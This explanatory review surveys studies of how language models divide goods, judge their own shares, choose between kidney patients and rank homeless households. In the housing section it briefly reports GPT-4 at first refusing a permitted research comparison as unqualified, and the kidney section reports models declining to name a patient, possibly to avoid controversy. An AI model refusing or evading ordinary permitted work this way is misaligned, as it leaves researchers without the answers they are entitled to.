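Choosing from a menu didn't always bring the models' choices closer to people's, either. In the six-good problem, only 9.3% of people had proposed the equal division, which gave everyone 45. Half had proposed another division on the menu, worth 52, 48 and 51, which would have left all three recipients better off.

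The four models Hosseini and Khanna tested pursued fairness only when the prompt used the word "fair". When asked for "an allocation" or the "most desirable" one, all four mostly maximised the total.

### Larger tests of models as planners

Cookson and colleagues generated tens of thousands of problems at random, because ten handcrafted ones might be unrepresentative. They also used 4,835 real cases from Spliddit.org, a website that helped people divide goods. They tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, so this evidence also concerns an older generation of models.

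Cookson and colleagues scored how close each division came to EF1. A score of 50% means that at least one person's share was worth only half of what EF1 requires. GPT-4o averaged 35%, Claude 36% and Gemini 17%, while all three achieved between 92% and 94% of the highest possible total welfare. They also ran an established algorithm that maximises the product of everyone's values instead of the sum. It always satisfied EF1 and reached 86% of the maximum welfare, so the models' divisions were much less fair for only a small gain in total welfare.

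In the random problems, some people's values added up to more than others', so maximising the total meant giving most of the goods to whoever reported the biggest numbers. As these differences grew, the models' EF1 scores fell while their welfare scores stayed high. The models did better on the Spliddit cases, in which everyone's values added up to 1,000. It made little difference whether the prompt described siblings dividing heirlooms or company teams dividing machines.

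Explaining EF1 as a fairness criterion raised the scores, but they still fell as the conflict with total welfare grew. The scores of GPT-4o and Gemini held steady only when the prompt presented EF1 as a purely mathematical problem, without mentioning fairness or goods, and Claude still favoured total welfare under that prompt. All the models had to reply with a division and no reasoning, so some of their unfair divisions may have been hasty.

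In *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard* (2025), Shi, Ma and colleagues tested 20 newer models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model acted as a manager and, over roughly 100 rounds, assigned questions one at a time to 12 smaller models acting as workers. Getting a question counted as a benefit to the worker. Efficiency was the number of correct answers relative to their cost. Equality was 1 minus the Gini coefficient, a common measure of inequality, so a score of 1 meant every worker got the same number of questions.

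| Manager | Equality | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Rule: choose whoever has had the fewest tasks | 0.959 | 38.90 |
| Rule: choose at random | 0.817 | 33.80 |
| Rule: choose among the most efficient workers so far | 0.250 | 122.19 |
| Kimi K2 (most equal model) | 0.637 | 47.61 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.594 | 53.89 |
| Hunyuan-TurboS (most efficient model) | 0.446 | 69.46 |
| GPT-5 (least equal model) | 0.415 | 44.26 |

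Every model distributed the tasks less equally than random choice would have. Shi and colleagues conclude that most models are strongly utilitarian, putting the group's output ahead of equality. Their figures only partly support this, because a simple rule that pursued efficiency was far more efficient than any model. GPT-5 distributed tasks less equally and less efficiently than DeepSeek-V3. Shi and colleagues attribute some of the poor results to managers who trusted initial ratings more than the workers' actual performance. Those managers favoured workers with good reputations, which is different from sacrificing equality for output.

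The managers' priorities were also easy to shift. When DeepSeek-V3 had to explain each choice in a single sentence, its equality score fell from 0.59 to 0.45. Promising rewards for equal distributions, or threatening penalties for unequal ones, raised equality by an average of 0.08 across ten models but usually reduced efficiency.

### Judging one's own share

A model may also have to represent one of the claimants, for example when it negotiates on someone's behalf. In *Fair Like Us?*, Han, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) cast each model as one of four pirates dividing ten items of treasure. They compared the models' answers with those of 150 people who had each answered ten questions in an earlier experiment. For each person, a separate run of each model answered the same questions in the same order, giving 1,500 responses per model.

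The participants were divided among five versions of the experiment, known as treatments.

| Treatment | Shares shown | Other pirates' valuations shown | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Own share only | No | Is your share acceptable? |
| 2 | Everyone's | No | Is your share acceptable? |
| 3 | Everyone's | No | Keep your share or swap? |
| 4 | Everyone's | Yes | Is your share acceptable? |
| 5 | Everyone's | Yes | Keep your share or swap? |

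In one example from treatment 1, the pirate values the whole treasure at $236 and receives a trophy worth $43 and a jacket worth $30. This $73 share is well above the proportional share of $59 ($236 ÷ 4). But the pirate can't see how the others split the remaining $163 worth of items. One of them might hold the diamond, the radio and the stone bust, which this pirate values at $101.

An example from treatment 2 is less clear-cut. The pirate gets $58 out of $241, just short of the proportional share of $60.25, while another share is worth $93. Without its diamond, that other share would be worth $53. From this pirate's point of view, the division satisfies EF1 but isn't envy-free.

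The models gave the same answers as the individual people they were paired with in 55% to 67% of cases. Newer and stronger models did no better. GPT-5.6-Terra, the most recent of the seven main models, matched 60.9% of answers, while the much smaller Phi-4-14B matched the most, 67.4%. No model could have matched everyone, because people facing the same question often disagreed. Models matched people most often when the share was very small or very large, which is also when people agreed most with one another.

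People and models ranked the criteria in broadly the same order, but most models were stricter. The table shows how often people and models accepted a share, either by calling it acceptable or by declining to swap it.

| | Envy-free | Proportional | Maximin share | PROP1 | EF1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 80.8% | 66.3% | 46.0% | 48.0% | 39.2% |
| DeepSeek-70B | 81.7% | 58.3% | 42.0% | 42.0% | 34.2% |
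| Phi-4-14B | 97.1% | 64.0% | 19.3% | 21.3% | 21.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96.3% | 48.0% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 4.6% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 100.0% | 47.3% | 0.7% | 0.7% | 4.2% |

In the maximin-share and PROP1 cases, the participant always had less than a quarter of the total value. In the EF1 cases, the participant would always have preferred someone else's share. People accepted such shares about 40% to 50% of the time, while GPT-5.6-Terra almost never did. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted every proportional share when it could see only its own share, but about a third of them when it could see everyone's. DeepSeek-70B accepted shares about as often as people did, but matched only 62.8% of their individual answers.

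In Treatment 5, participants saw how much each pirate valued the others' shares, so they could tell who would gain from a swap. When a swap would leave both pirates at least as well off, every model made it at least 80% of the time, while people made it 47.5% of the time. When a swap would help another pirate at the participant's expense, people made it 17.1% of the time. Six of the seven models never did, and Gemma-3-27B did 2.4% of the time. Han and colleagues read these swaps by people as consistent with concern for others. Some may have been mistakes, since people also passed up more than half of the swaps that would have hurt nobody.

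Han and colleagues point out that a strict standard of fairness can leave everyone worse off. Exactly fair divisions often don't exist, and an agent that holds out for one could reject a deal that the person it represents would have accepted.

The fairness standard the models applied also depended on the question they were asked. Han and colleagues had another model label the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek-70B and Phi-4. When these models were shown only their own share, their reasoning was mostly about whether it was proportional. When they were asked about swapping, it was mostly about their own gain, unless the division was envy-free. A company that builds a negotiating agent may therefore set the agent's fairness criterion unintentionally through its choice of question.

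### Training on human answers

One possible remedy is fine-tuning, or training an existing model further on examples of the desired behaviour. Han and colleagues fine-tuned Phi-4-14B and Gemma-3-27B on 1,190 of the human answers using low-rank adaptation, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. They then tested the models on 310 answers to questions the models hadn't seen.

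Phi-4's accuracy rose in treatments 2 and 4, where it was shown every share and had to say whether its own was acceptable. But it had switched from mostly answering "no" to always answering "yes". If three-quarters of people accept their shares, a model that always answers "yes" will be right three-quarters of the time, whatever the shares contain. Phi-4 had learned the most common answer and no longer distinguished good shares from bad ones. Its accuracy on the swapping questions didn't improve, and Gemma's fell by more than 40%.

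Han and colleagues blame the small dataset and don't rule out fine-tuning in general. More data might not be enough if each question still has a single correct label, since those labels don't show that people were divided. Han and colleagues suggest training on the whole spread of answers and reporting results separately for questions where people agree and questions where they don't.

### What the numbers leave out

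The human answers in *Fair Like Us?* came mostly from the United States and Canada, so they can't show what people elsewhere would accept. The assumption that values add up is also unrealistic for many goods. For example, a second cooking stove is rarely worth as much as the first.

The criteria take no account of need, merit or past disadvantage. Han and colleagues also tested a version that replaced the pirates with refugees and the treasure with disaster supplies. Most models' responses changed little, but Phi-4, when it could see only its own share, accepted every proportional share of treasure and only 27% of the proportional shares of supplies. The prompt still reduced each item to a number, without the distinction between needing and liking that mattered to Yaari and Bar-Hillel's respondents. Two refugees who gave the same numbers would be described identically, even if one had lost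 everything and the other had a warm house to return to.

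## Choosing between patients

Dickerson and colleagues found that models allocating a single kidney nearly always picked a patient, even when the prompt offered a coin flip. Hosseini and colleagues, three of whom had worked on the first study, later found that most models preferred a lottery.

### Fourteen pairs of patients

Dickerson and colleagues took their 14 pairs of patients from *Indecision Modeling* (McElfresh, Chan and colleagues, 2020), a study of how people make such choices. Each patient is 18, 32, 55 or 90 years old, has zero, one or two child dependants, and had zero, one or two alcoholic drinks a day before diagnosis. According to the prompt, the operation almost always succeeds and the patient who misses out will probably die within a year. Three pairs differ only in age, three only in drinking and three only in dependants. The other five differ in two or all three respects.

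When the patients differed only in age or drinking, the models generally chose as most people did, favouring the younger patient or the lighter drinker. GPT-4o also agreed with most people in choosing the patient with more dependants, but Claude 3.5 Haiku usually chose the one with fewer. When the patients differed in age or drinking as well as dependants, GPT-4o's choices no longer matched people's. Between a 32-year-old with two dependants and an 18-year-old with none, GPT-4o chose the 18-year-old every time, while Gemini 2.0 Flash chose the 32-year-old in 97% of its runs.

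People chose the less popular patient in 17.3% of their answers, compared with 0.2% to 6.2% for the models. The results for individual pairs show that these percentages compare each model's answers with its own usual answer, so they measure consistency rather than agreement with people. Claude 3.5 Haiku scored 6.2% even though it usually disagreed with most people about dependants.

Repeated runs of one model aren't equivalent to answers from many people, but Dickerson and colleagues defend comparing the two because anyone who used a model for such decisions would consult the same system repeatedly. If a sixth of people would choose one patient and the model always chooses the other, its users won't learn from it that people disagree about the case.

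### When the facts pull in different directions

To find out which facts mattered most, Dickerson and colleagues used eight patient profiles from an earlier experiment with 289 people. Each patient was 30 or 70 years old, had one drink a month or five a day, and was either otherwise healthy or in remission from skin cancer. The researchers paired every profile with every other, for 28 comparisons, and gave each model the full set 30 times.

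People and models agreed on the two strongest profiles and the two weakest. For the profiles in between, people tended to put age ahead of drinking, while many of the models did the reverse. Some models also decided by a single fact whenever the patients differed on it. Both DeepSeek models did this with age, consistently preferring a 30-year-old who had five drinks a day and a history of cancer to a healthy 70-year-old who hardly drank. Llama 3.3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash did it with drinking, choosing the lighter drinker whatever the patients' age or health. This is called a lexicographic ordering because it works like a dictionary, where the second letter matters only if the first letters are the same. People, by contrast, could prefer the older patient if the younger one both drank heavily and had had cancer.

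These priorities depended on how the researchers ran the test. In the main experiment, the models could see their earlier answers, as a person would remember theirs. When each comparison began a new conversation, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku switched from putting drinking first to putting age first. When Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 Pro had to choose between a young heavy drinker and an old light drinker in the same health, they chose whoever was labelled Patient A, regardless of age or drinking.

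A third set of cases, from *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024), included facts such as criminal records, time on the waiting list and expected years of life gained. When one patient had the advantage on every count, more than 90% of people typically chose that patient, and so did the models. When the advantages conflicted, most models sided with the human minority in several cases. These models gave more weight than people did to the years of life gained and the hours the patient could work after the operation, and less to waiting time and obesity. A test made up mostly of easy cases would therefore have made the models look much closer to people than they were.

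### Flipping a coin

McElfresh and colleagues gave one group of 62 people the option of flipping a coin and made another group of 60 choose a patient. Both groups answered the same 15 questions. The first group chose to flip the coin in 275 of its 930 answers, or about 30%.

Many people who chose to flip a coin were probably leaning towards one of the patients. Among people who had to choose, the more popular patient got 83% of the answers. In the group that could choose the coin, dividing the coin answers evenly between the patients gives that patient 77%, which is too low, and discarding them gives 89%, which is too high. Researchers often assume that people flip a coin only when the patients seem equal. If that were true, the even division should have given about 83%. If the groups were otherwise alike, about seven in ten of the coin answers would have gone to the more popular patient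 under a forced choice.

Whether people can say they are undecided matters to anyone who wants to follow public opinion. McElfresh and colleagues give the example of a vote that X wins by ten to six when everyone must choose. If undecided voters can abstain, X gets four votes, Y gets five and seven people abstain. Which option should win depends on why those seven abstained.

McElfresh and colleagues turned several possible reasons into formulas. In the simplest, a person places a value *u* on giving the kidney to each patient and has a general inclination λ to flip a coin. The three possible answers then get these scores:

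- Choose A: *S* = *u*(A) − *u*(B)
- Choose B: *S* = *u*(B) − *u*(A)
- Flip a coin: *S* = λ

The probability of an answer is *e* raised to the power of its score, divided by the sum of that quantity for all three answers. With λ at 0.5, the probability of flipping the coin is 45% if the person values the two options equally, 35% if A is worth one unit more than B, and 8% if A is worth three units more. In other versions, people flip when neither patient seems deserving, when both do, or when neither is better in every respect. In the last version, someone might flip a coin between a young drinker and an older non-drinker despite having a clear overall favourite.

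When Dickerson and colleagues added "Flip a coin" as an option for the 14 pairs, the models hardly ever chose it. Claude 3.5 Haiku chose it more than the others, but still much less often than people did. The researchers then replaced the coin with statements that matched particular reasons for indecision, such as "Both patients deserve the kidney" or "Both patients are too similar", and also with "I need more information". These changes affected some models, but indecision remained rare.

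### Training models on people's choices

Dickerson and colleagues next tried to bring models closer to people's judgments by fine-tuning four small open models with low-rank adaptation. The data came from 132 people who had each judged 40 pairs. The researchers trained the models on each person's first 30 answers (3,960 in all) and tested them on the remaining 10.

All four models improved after fine-tuning. The best, Qwen-3-14B, went from predicting 58.0% of the choices to 76.7% when people had to pick a patient, and from 45.2% to 65.8% when a coin flip was available. After fine-tuning, it did about as well as a decision tree, a far simpler program that sorts cases through a short series of yes-or-no questions. The tree has no background knowledge of kidneys, drinking or death, but it scored 77.6% and 64.4% on the same tasks.

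Before training, none of the models chose to flip a coin. Afterwards they often did, but more than 60% of their flips came in cases where the person had picked a patient, and they did not flip in more than 75% of the cases where the person had. A developer who checked only how often the models flipped could easily mistake this for humanlike hesitation.

Putting examples in the prompt worked even less well. Dickerson and colleagues gave larger models 20 of a person's decisions and asked them to predict that person's next 20. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose from 58.5% to 64.2%, but GPT-4o's fell from 60.5% to 57.2%. A decision tree trained on the same 20 decisions reached 76.6%, so the examples contained a usable pattern.

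### Blaming a patient and withholding the kidney

In the 14 pairs, a model's preference for the lighter drinker could reflect blame for the heavier drinker or a prediction that the heavier drinker would do worse. Hosseini and colleagues measured blame separately, using 19 configurations of their 12 models (a model tested both with and without reasoning counts as two). The human answers came from two earlier surveys, which recruited 200 and 520 people online.

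In the first set of stories, Patient B had a habit that can damage the kidneys: smoking, heavy drinking, drug use or a poor diet. Patient A had no such habit and got the kidney for that reason. Ratings of B's responsibility run from 1 (definitely not responsible) to 5 (definitely responsible).

| B's responsibility for | People | Reasoning models | Other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| The habit | 4.42 | 4.41 | 4.45 |
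| The kidney disease | 3.94 | 3.91 | 3.66 |
| Not getting the transplant | 3.56 | 3.55 | 3.23 |

Across all 19 configurations, the average rating of B's responsibility for the habit was 4.43, almost identical to people's 4.42. When B gave up the habit after the diagnosis, both people and models barely changed that rating, but people lowered their rating of B's responsibility for missing the transplant by 0.79 points and models lowered theirs by 0.89.

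In the second set of stories, people and models decided who should get the kidney. B had now given up the habit and was unlikely to relapse, and B's doctor expected B to recover as well and live as long as A. People gave the kidney to A in 67.6% of their answers and to B in only 3.2%, and chose a lottery in the rest. Reasoning models chose A in 9.4% of their answers and other models in 24.7%. Across all models, 82.6% of answers chose a lottery. Models also agreed more strongly than people that it would be unfair to decide based on B's habit, averaging 5.6 on a seven-point scale against 3.9 for people.

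Two models behaved quite differently from the rest. Llama 4 Scout chose A almost every time and never chose a lottery, so its choices were harsher than people's. GPT-5.4 mini came closest to the human pattern but gave the kidney to B in about 20% of its answers.

Hosseini and colleagues call this difference between the models' ratings and their choices the judgment-consequence gap. However, the near-perfect agreement about responsibility comes from the first set of stories, and the choices come from the second. In the second set, the models rated B's responsibility for the kidney failure at 3.89 out of 7, while people rated it at 5.17. Much of this difference came from stories in which B could not have known about the risk. When B did know, the models' rating was 5.07, close to the human average, but they still chose A only 24.2% of the time. The gap therefore exists even where models and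 people hold B about equally responsible for the disease, although the models were still less willing to say that missing the transplant was B's own fault.

#### Whether the patient knew the risk

In some versions of the story, B knew the habit could cause kidney failure. In others, B did not know but could easily have found out, or had no easy way of finding out. People's average ratings differed by no more than 0.61 points across these versions. The models answered similarly whether B knew or could easily have found out, but were much more lenient when B had no easy way of finding out. Their rating of B's responsibility for the kidney failure fell from 5.07 to 2.08, and the share of answers giving A the kidney fell from 24.2% to 7.5%.

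The models were about equally lenient when someone had told B the habit was safe, and it hardly mattered whether the bad advice came from a person or an AI agent. Hosseini and colleagues point out that health information is unequally available, so this leniency would mostly help patients from poorly informed communities. Some people would call that fair, while others would say that what B once knew doesn't affect who needs a kidney now.

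#### Reasoning and other treatments

Switching on reasoning generally made models hold B more responsible. In the seven models that Hosseini and colleagues tested both ways, average responsibility ratings rose by 0.36 points for the disease and 0.56 for missing the transplant. Yet the models also chose a lottery more often, in 88.0% of cases, up from 81.5%. Most of that increase came from two models: DeepSeek-V4-Pro, whose choices of A fell from 32.8% to 1.7%, and GPT-5.4 mini, whose choices of A fell from 58.9% to 46.1%. The other five had little room to change because they chose A in 5% of cases or fewer, with or without reasoning.

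The models also preferred lotteries when the scarce treatment was an expensive lung cancer drug or a hip replacement. In stories about smoking, they chose the non-smoker in 16.0% of kidney cases, 11.9% of lung cancer cases and 23.3% of hip cases. The differences between these averages were not statistically significant, but a few models' choices changed sharply with the treatment. Without reasoning, Claude Haiku 4.5 chose a lottery every time for kidneys and lung cancer but gave the hip replacement to the non-smoker in 85% of cases. Smoking had not caused the hip problem, but the story included a warning that it makes infection and poor healing more likely after surgery, which gave the model a medical reason to choose the non-smoker.

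### Why the two studies disagree about lotteries

Hosseini and colleagues tested whether five models chose the third option more often when it was worded "decide randomly" rather than "flip a coin". The models chose it in 79.3% of cases when the wording was "decide randomly", 77.8% when it was "leave it to chance" and 73.5% when it was "flip a coin". The wording made some difference, but far too little to explain the disagreement.

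Hosseini and colleagues offer another explanation. The patients in the earlier study differed in ways that models treat as good reasons for choosing, such as age and dependants. In the later study, the only difference was a past habit that someone might blame B for, and models would not choose on that basis.

The 14 pairs allow a partial test of this explanation, because the patients in three of them differ only in drinking. If models won't choose between patients because of blame alone, they should have flipped the coin in those three. They rarely did in the main experiment, but some models did when Dickerson and colleagues asked about each pair in a new conversation. Gemini 1.5 Pro then always flipped the coin in two of the drinking pairs, and DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 always did so in one.

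A patient's drinking can also matter for different reasons. For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 Americans about kidney allocation. Some thought past drinking or smoking mattered because it suggested how well a patient would look after the new kidney. Others thought patients should be held responsible for these habits. The earlier study's prompt did not rule out the first reason, whereas in the later study's prompt both patients had the same prospects. The evidence therefore better supports a narrower explanation, that models leave the choice to chance when the prompt specifies that the habit makes no medical difference. The hip replacement results also fit this narrower explanation.

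Other differences between the studies may have contributed. Only one model, Llama 3.3 70B, appears in both, and most of the later study's models are much newer. The later study also asked models to choose a patient alongside a question about whether it would be unfair to decide by B's habit, and gave each model many similar stories in one conversation. When the researchers asked every question separately, the share of lotteries fell from 83% to 64%, still a majority, so the surrounding questions had clearly encouraged lotteries. A more direct test would give the same models the three drinking pairs with and without a doctor's assurance that both patients will do equally well.

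### What might lie behind the preference

Hosseini and colleagues think most of the models follow an egalitarian rule, under which patients with the same medical prospects deserve the same chance whatever they did in the past. The models' high ratings for unfairness support this, as does the reasoning five of them wrote when the researchers repeated the kidney question. In 279 answers, a model held B highly responsible but still chose a lottery. In 97% of these, the model acknowledged B's responsibility but set it aside, citing fairness or equal treatment.

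That evidence has several weaknesses. A program assigned most of the labels by looking for keywords, a method Hosseini and colleagues themselves call coarse. It also applies the fairness label readily, since almost any defence of a lottery mentions equal chances. OpenAI does not release its models' internal reasoning, so the two GPT models instead wrote an explanation on request before answering. For any of the models, the written reason may not be what produced the choice, since a model could learn to avoid blaming patients and separately learn that fairness is a respectable reason to cite.

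Blame affected some of the models' choices, though much less than it affected people's. Models chose A about three times as often when B had known the risk as when B had no way of knowing it.

The preference may also come from training. Developers commonly train models on human ratings of their answers, and raters may mark down answers that look discriminatory. Hosseini and colleagues doubt that this explains everything, because the models called the alternative unfair and chose lotteries more often when they reasoned. But the same training could have taught a model to do both. It could also have taught the model a genuine egalitarian rule, so a preference that comes from training may still reflect such a rule. Comparing the same model before and after this training would show how much the training contributed, but neither kidney study did that.

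The models might also just be avoiding a controversial choice. When Hosseini and colleagues replaced the lottery with "decline to choose", five models still picked the third option in 59.1% of cases. Declining gives neither patient a chance of the kidney, so a preference for equal chances alone wouldn't explain choosing it. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite chose the third option every time in both versions. We therefore can't tell from their results whether they favor lotteries or are reluctant to name a patient.

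Avoidance doesn't explain all of the answers. The five models together chose the third option about 20 percentage points less often when it no longer offered equal chances, so some of their answers depended on what the option meant. The models in the earlier study also readily chose between people by age, which is controversial. The egalitarian reading accounts for more of the evidence than avoidance does, but it fits some models much better than others. In the reasoning experiment, GPT-5.5 chose a lottery in all 90 of its answers, while GPT-5.4 mini did so in 41% of its answers.

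### How settled people's own answers are

Both studies measure models against people, who often disagree on these questions and sometimes change their answers. Keswani and colleagues asked their 20 interviewees to imagine advising a hospital committee and gave them all the same two difficult pairs of patients. The interviewees split 14 to 6 on one pair and 12 to 8 on the other.

In the pair that divided the interviewees more evenly, Patient A had a dependant and would gain 10 years of life, while Patient B had none and would gain 20. One interviewee chose B for the extra years. Another chose A, because with 10 more years A might leave behind a young adult instead of a child, but added that "I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision." A third thought the advantages cancelled out and chose based on who had waited longer.

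Even people who agreed that a fact mattered used it differently. Many wanted to give priority to patients with dependants because more people would benefit, while others thought that was unfair to people without children. One interviewee cared whether a patient had any dependants but refused to weigh one child's loss against two. Dickerson and colleagues varied only the number of dependants in three pairs, two of which compared one dependant with two. That interviewee would consider those two pairs ties. A model that always picks the patient with two dependants would match the majority in those pairs, but its choices would not reflect this objection.

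While explaining their views, four of the 20 changed their minds about whether something mattered. One first dismissed the number of hours a patient could work, then used it as a sign of how good the patient's life would be. Six were unsure of their decisions, and some said they might decide differently with more information about the patients.

*On The Stability of Moral Preferences* studied the same problem over a longer period. In two experiments, with 30 and 82 participants, people chose which patient should get a kidney, and some of the choices were repeated in up to ten sessions over two weeks. According to Keswani and colleagues, who took their two difficult pairs from that work, many participants changed their answers between sessions, especially on the choices they found hardest. Repeating the choices is a closer human counterpart to asking one model the same question 60 times. A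 survey that asks each person once can't distinguish people who firmly disagree from people whose answers would change.

Given this instability, a small difference between a model and the majority on a hard pair may mean very little. But uncertainty among individuals seems unlikely to explain the much larger gap over lotteries, between 67.6% and 9.4%. It is less clear whom the human figure represents, because most participants were from Western countries. Hosseini and colleagues note that beliefs about what people deserve vary between cultures, so the same models might be closer to or further from people elsewhere.

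## Ranking real households for housing help

The kidney studies gave each model a few facts about each patient. An office that helps homeless people has much more information. In St. Louis, Missouri, single adults seeking housing answer a 35-question survey and families answer one with 54 questions, on matters such as debts, prescriptions and nights in jail. Some answers are blank. The office also has a rule about who comes first, but its caseworkers don't always follow it.

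The political theorist Jon Elster used the term "local justice" for the principles that particular institutions, such as transplant programmes and draft boards, use to share out scarce goods and burdens. *Local Justice and the Algorithmic Allocation of Scarce Societal Resources* (Das, 2021) describes three of these principles: help whoever is worst off now, whoever will be best off afterwards, or whoever will gain the most. Suppose three households have a 10%, 40% and 80% chance of staying housed without help, and a 25%, 75% and 90% chance with it. The first household has the greatest need, the third will have the best outcome, and the second will gain the most. Most homelessness services in the United States put need first, whereas battlefield medics usually treat those who will gain the most.

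Caseworkers are what Michael Lipsky called "street-level bureaucrats", public employees who deal directly with people and have discretion over how to apply policy. *Discretionary Trees* (Pokharel, Das and Fowler, 2023) studied housing decisions from a period when St. Louis had no formula for them. It found that caseworkers' use of discretion was far from random, and that they sometimes gave intensive help to less vulnerable households that stood to gain more from it.

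### Ten pairs of households

Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2025), in *Street-Level AI*, tested models on simple comparisons and real records. The simple comparisons came from *Just Resource Allocation?*, in which Kube, Das and colleagues asked 458 people online to judge ten pairs of households. One household in each pair would get transitional housing, which is long-term and comes with a case manager, and the other would get a place in an emergency shelter. The profiles included details such as family size, income and disability. Some versions also included the predicted risk (low, medium or high) that the household would be homeless again within two years.

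Eight models judged each pair ten times under each of four conditions.

| What the model had to go on | Result |
|---|---|
| Household details | Models mostly repeated their answer to a given pair, but favoured the higher-risk household in some pairs and the lower-risk one in others |
| Predicted risk | Seven models consistently favoured the lower-risk household, and GPT-3.5 Turbo the higher-risk one |
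| Household details, after making its own prediction | Much the same as with details alone |
| Household details and predicted risk | Most models moved towards the choices they had made from risk alone |

People had also chosen inconsistently from the details and much more consistently once they knew the risks. Making predictions first had shifted about a third of people towards lower-risk households, but it did not shift the models in this way. The resemblance between people and models is only broad, since Pokharel and colleagues compared patterns of choices, not how often a model agreed with a majority. GPT-4 also refused at first on the grounds that it was unqualified, and the researchers repeated the question until it chose.

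Judging as the public does would not make a model suitable for ranking households for housing help. When given only the risks of becoming homeless again, seven of the eight models favoured the household at lower risk, which is the reverse of putting the most vulnerable first.

### Turning choices into a ranking

For the second task, Pokharel and colleagues used St. Louis records from 2021 to 2024, covering 325 single adults, 698 families and 561 young people. The city had scored these households in two ways. The VI-SPDAT, which more than a thousand North American communities have used, turns the survey answers into a vulnerability score. The Risk/Medical Frailty Score uses 25 other questions, many of them about illness.

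The records were confidential, so the researchers used only models they could run on their own computers. These were Llama 3 8B and DeepSeek 7B, both far smaller than most of the models in the first task. The models compared two households at a time. Even the 325 single adults make 52,650 possible pairs, so the researchers drew about 40% of the pairs at random.

They combined the answers with Rank Centrality, a method that Negahban, Oh and Shah (2012) developed. It works like a random walk that tends to move towards households that won their comparisons. Suppose a model compares households K, L and M ten times per pair. It favours K over L eight times, L over M seven times, and M over K six times. No ranking fits all three results. The probability of moving from household *i* to household *j* is:

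P(*i* → *j*) = (share of their comparisons that *j* won) ÷ *d*

Here *d* is the largest number of opponents any household faced, which is 2. K won 80% of its comparisons with L, so the walk moves from L to K with probability 0.8 ÷ 2 = 0.4. The walk can also stay where it is.

| From | To K | To L | To M |
|---|---|---|---|
| K | 60% | 10% | 30% |
| L | 40% | 45% | 15% |
| M | 20% | 35% | 45% |

In the long run, the walk spends 42% of its time at K, 31% at M and 27% at L, and these shares are the households' scores. L and M each won nine of their 20 comparisons, and L usually beat M. M still ranks higher because most of its wins were against K, the strongest household.

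### Two runs, two different rankings

Pokharel and colleagues ran the whole procedure twice for each model and compared the rankings using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 for identical orders, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. Two numbers in a cell are for the first and second runs.

| Rankings compared | Single adults | Families | Young people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama's two runs | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.20 |
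| DeepSeek's two runs | 0.48 | 0.28 | 0.03 |
| Llama and VI-SPDAT | −0.18, −0.19 | −0.07, −0.20 | −0.15, −0.16 |
| DeepSeek and VI-SPDAT | 0.12, 0.07 | 0.22, 0.17 | 0.06, 0.04 |
| Llama and frailty score | −0.01, 0.12 | 0.09, −0.01 | −0.02, −0.03 |
| DeepSeek and frailty score | 0.16, 0.15 | 0.12, 0.08 | 0.07, 0.03 |

A household's place in the queue would therefore have depended heavily on which run the office used. The researchers also report that the two models disagreed. They give no correlation between the two models' rankings, but Llama's rankings all had a slight negative correlation with the VI-SPDAT, while DeepSeek's had a slight positive one.

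The same answer could raise a family's position in one ranking and lower it in another, as sleeping in a car did in Llama's first two rankings. Unanswered questions were among the strongest influences on the rankings of families and young people.

Llama's negative correlations may partly come from the prompt. Llama was asked which household to prioritise for transitional housing but not told that the most vulnerable should come first. Pokharel and colleagues treat each choice as a judgment about vulnerability, but a model could have chosen the household most likely to do well, as most models did in the first task when they were given the risks.

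The researchers also checked whether the rankings predicted who had received intensive housing help. They measured this with the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen recipient ranks above a randomly chosen non-recipient, so 0.5 is no better than chance. For single adults, the VI-SPDAT scored 0.69, the frailty score 0.60, Llama 0.62 in both runs, and DeepSeek 0.52 and 0.51. For families and young people, all the models and official scores had AUCs between 0.51 and 0.57. Pokharel and colleagues conclude that the models predicted caseworkers' decisions less well than the official scores did. That is true of the VI-SPDAT for single adults, but Llama did about as well as the frailty score in that group, and neither the models nor the official scores did much better than chance for the other two groups.

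### Why the pairs looked more stable

The two tasks differed in too many ways to show that models can handle simple comparisons but not long lists. The ranking task used smaller models, much longer records and no risk predictions. Each run also drew its own sample of pairs, so two rankings could differ even if the model always gave the same answer to the same pair.

The scoring method may have added to the instability. *Street-Level AI* describes scaling each household's probabilities so that the walk always moved to another household. In the example above, this would bring the scores closer together, at 35% for K, 34% for M and 31% for L, making them easier to reorder by chance. When Negahban and colleagues simulated several similar variants of their method, errors persisted however many times they compared each pair.

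A follow-up suggests that the instability was not a fixed property of the models. In *Can LLMs Rank?*, Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026) tested three small models, again including Llama 3 8B, on the same St. Louis records. They measured agreement between runs with Kendall's τ, the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. A τ of 0.90 means that the two rankings agreed on 95% of pairs. Llama scored 0.90 for single adults, 0.88 for families and 0.92 for young people. Across the three models, τ ranged from about 0.85 to 0.93.

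The researchers had revised the prompt repeatedly to make the answers more consistent. They say it helped to define vulnerability, allow ties and ask for a short reason. They also set the temperature to 0.1, so the models' answers varied little. Because they compared the same model under quite different conditions, these results don't show which change mattered most.

The new prompt also changed the question, defining the more vulnerable household as the one more likely to need homeless services again within two years, even after receiving help now. Answering this requires only a prediction, because the researchers had already made the value judgment when they decided to rank households by it. Their definition also differs slightly from need in Das's sense, which depends on how a household would fare without help. Of the three households described earlier, the first would still rank highest,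 but a household with a 5% chance of staying housed without help and a 95% chance with it would rank last.

*Can LLMs Rank?* did not compare the new rankings with the official scores or with caseworkers' decisions, so those rankings could be consistent and still wrong. Neither study tested a large or recent model on the St. Louis records. Their results show how much a prompt and a procedure can change a ranking, but not how well today's best models would do, or how any model would do in another city.

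### What a model should be compared with

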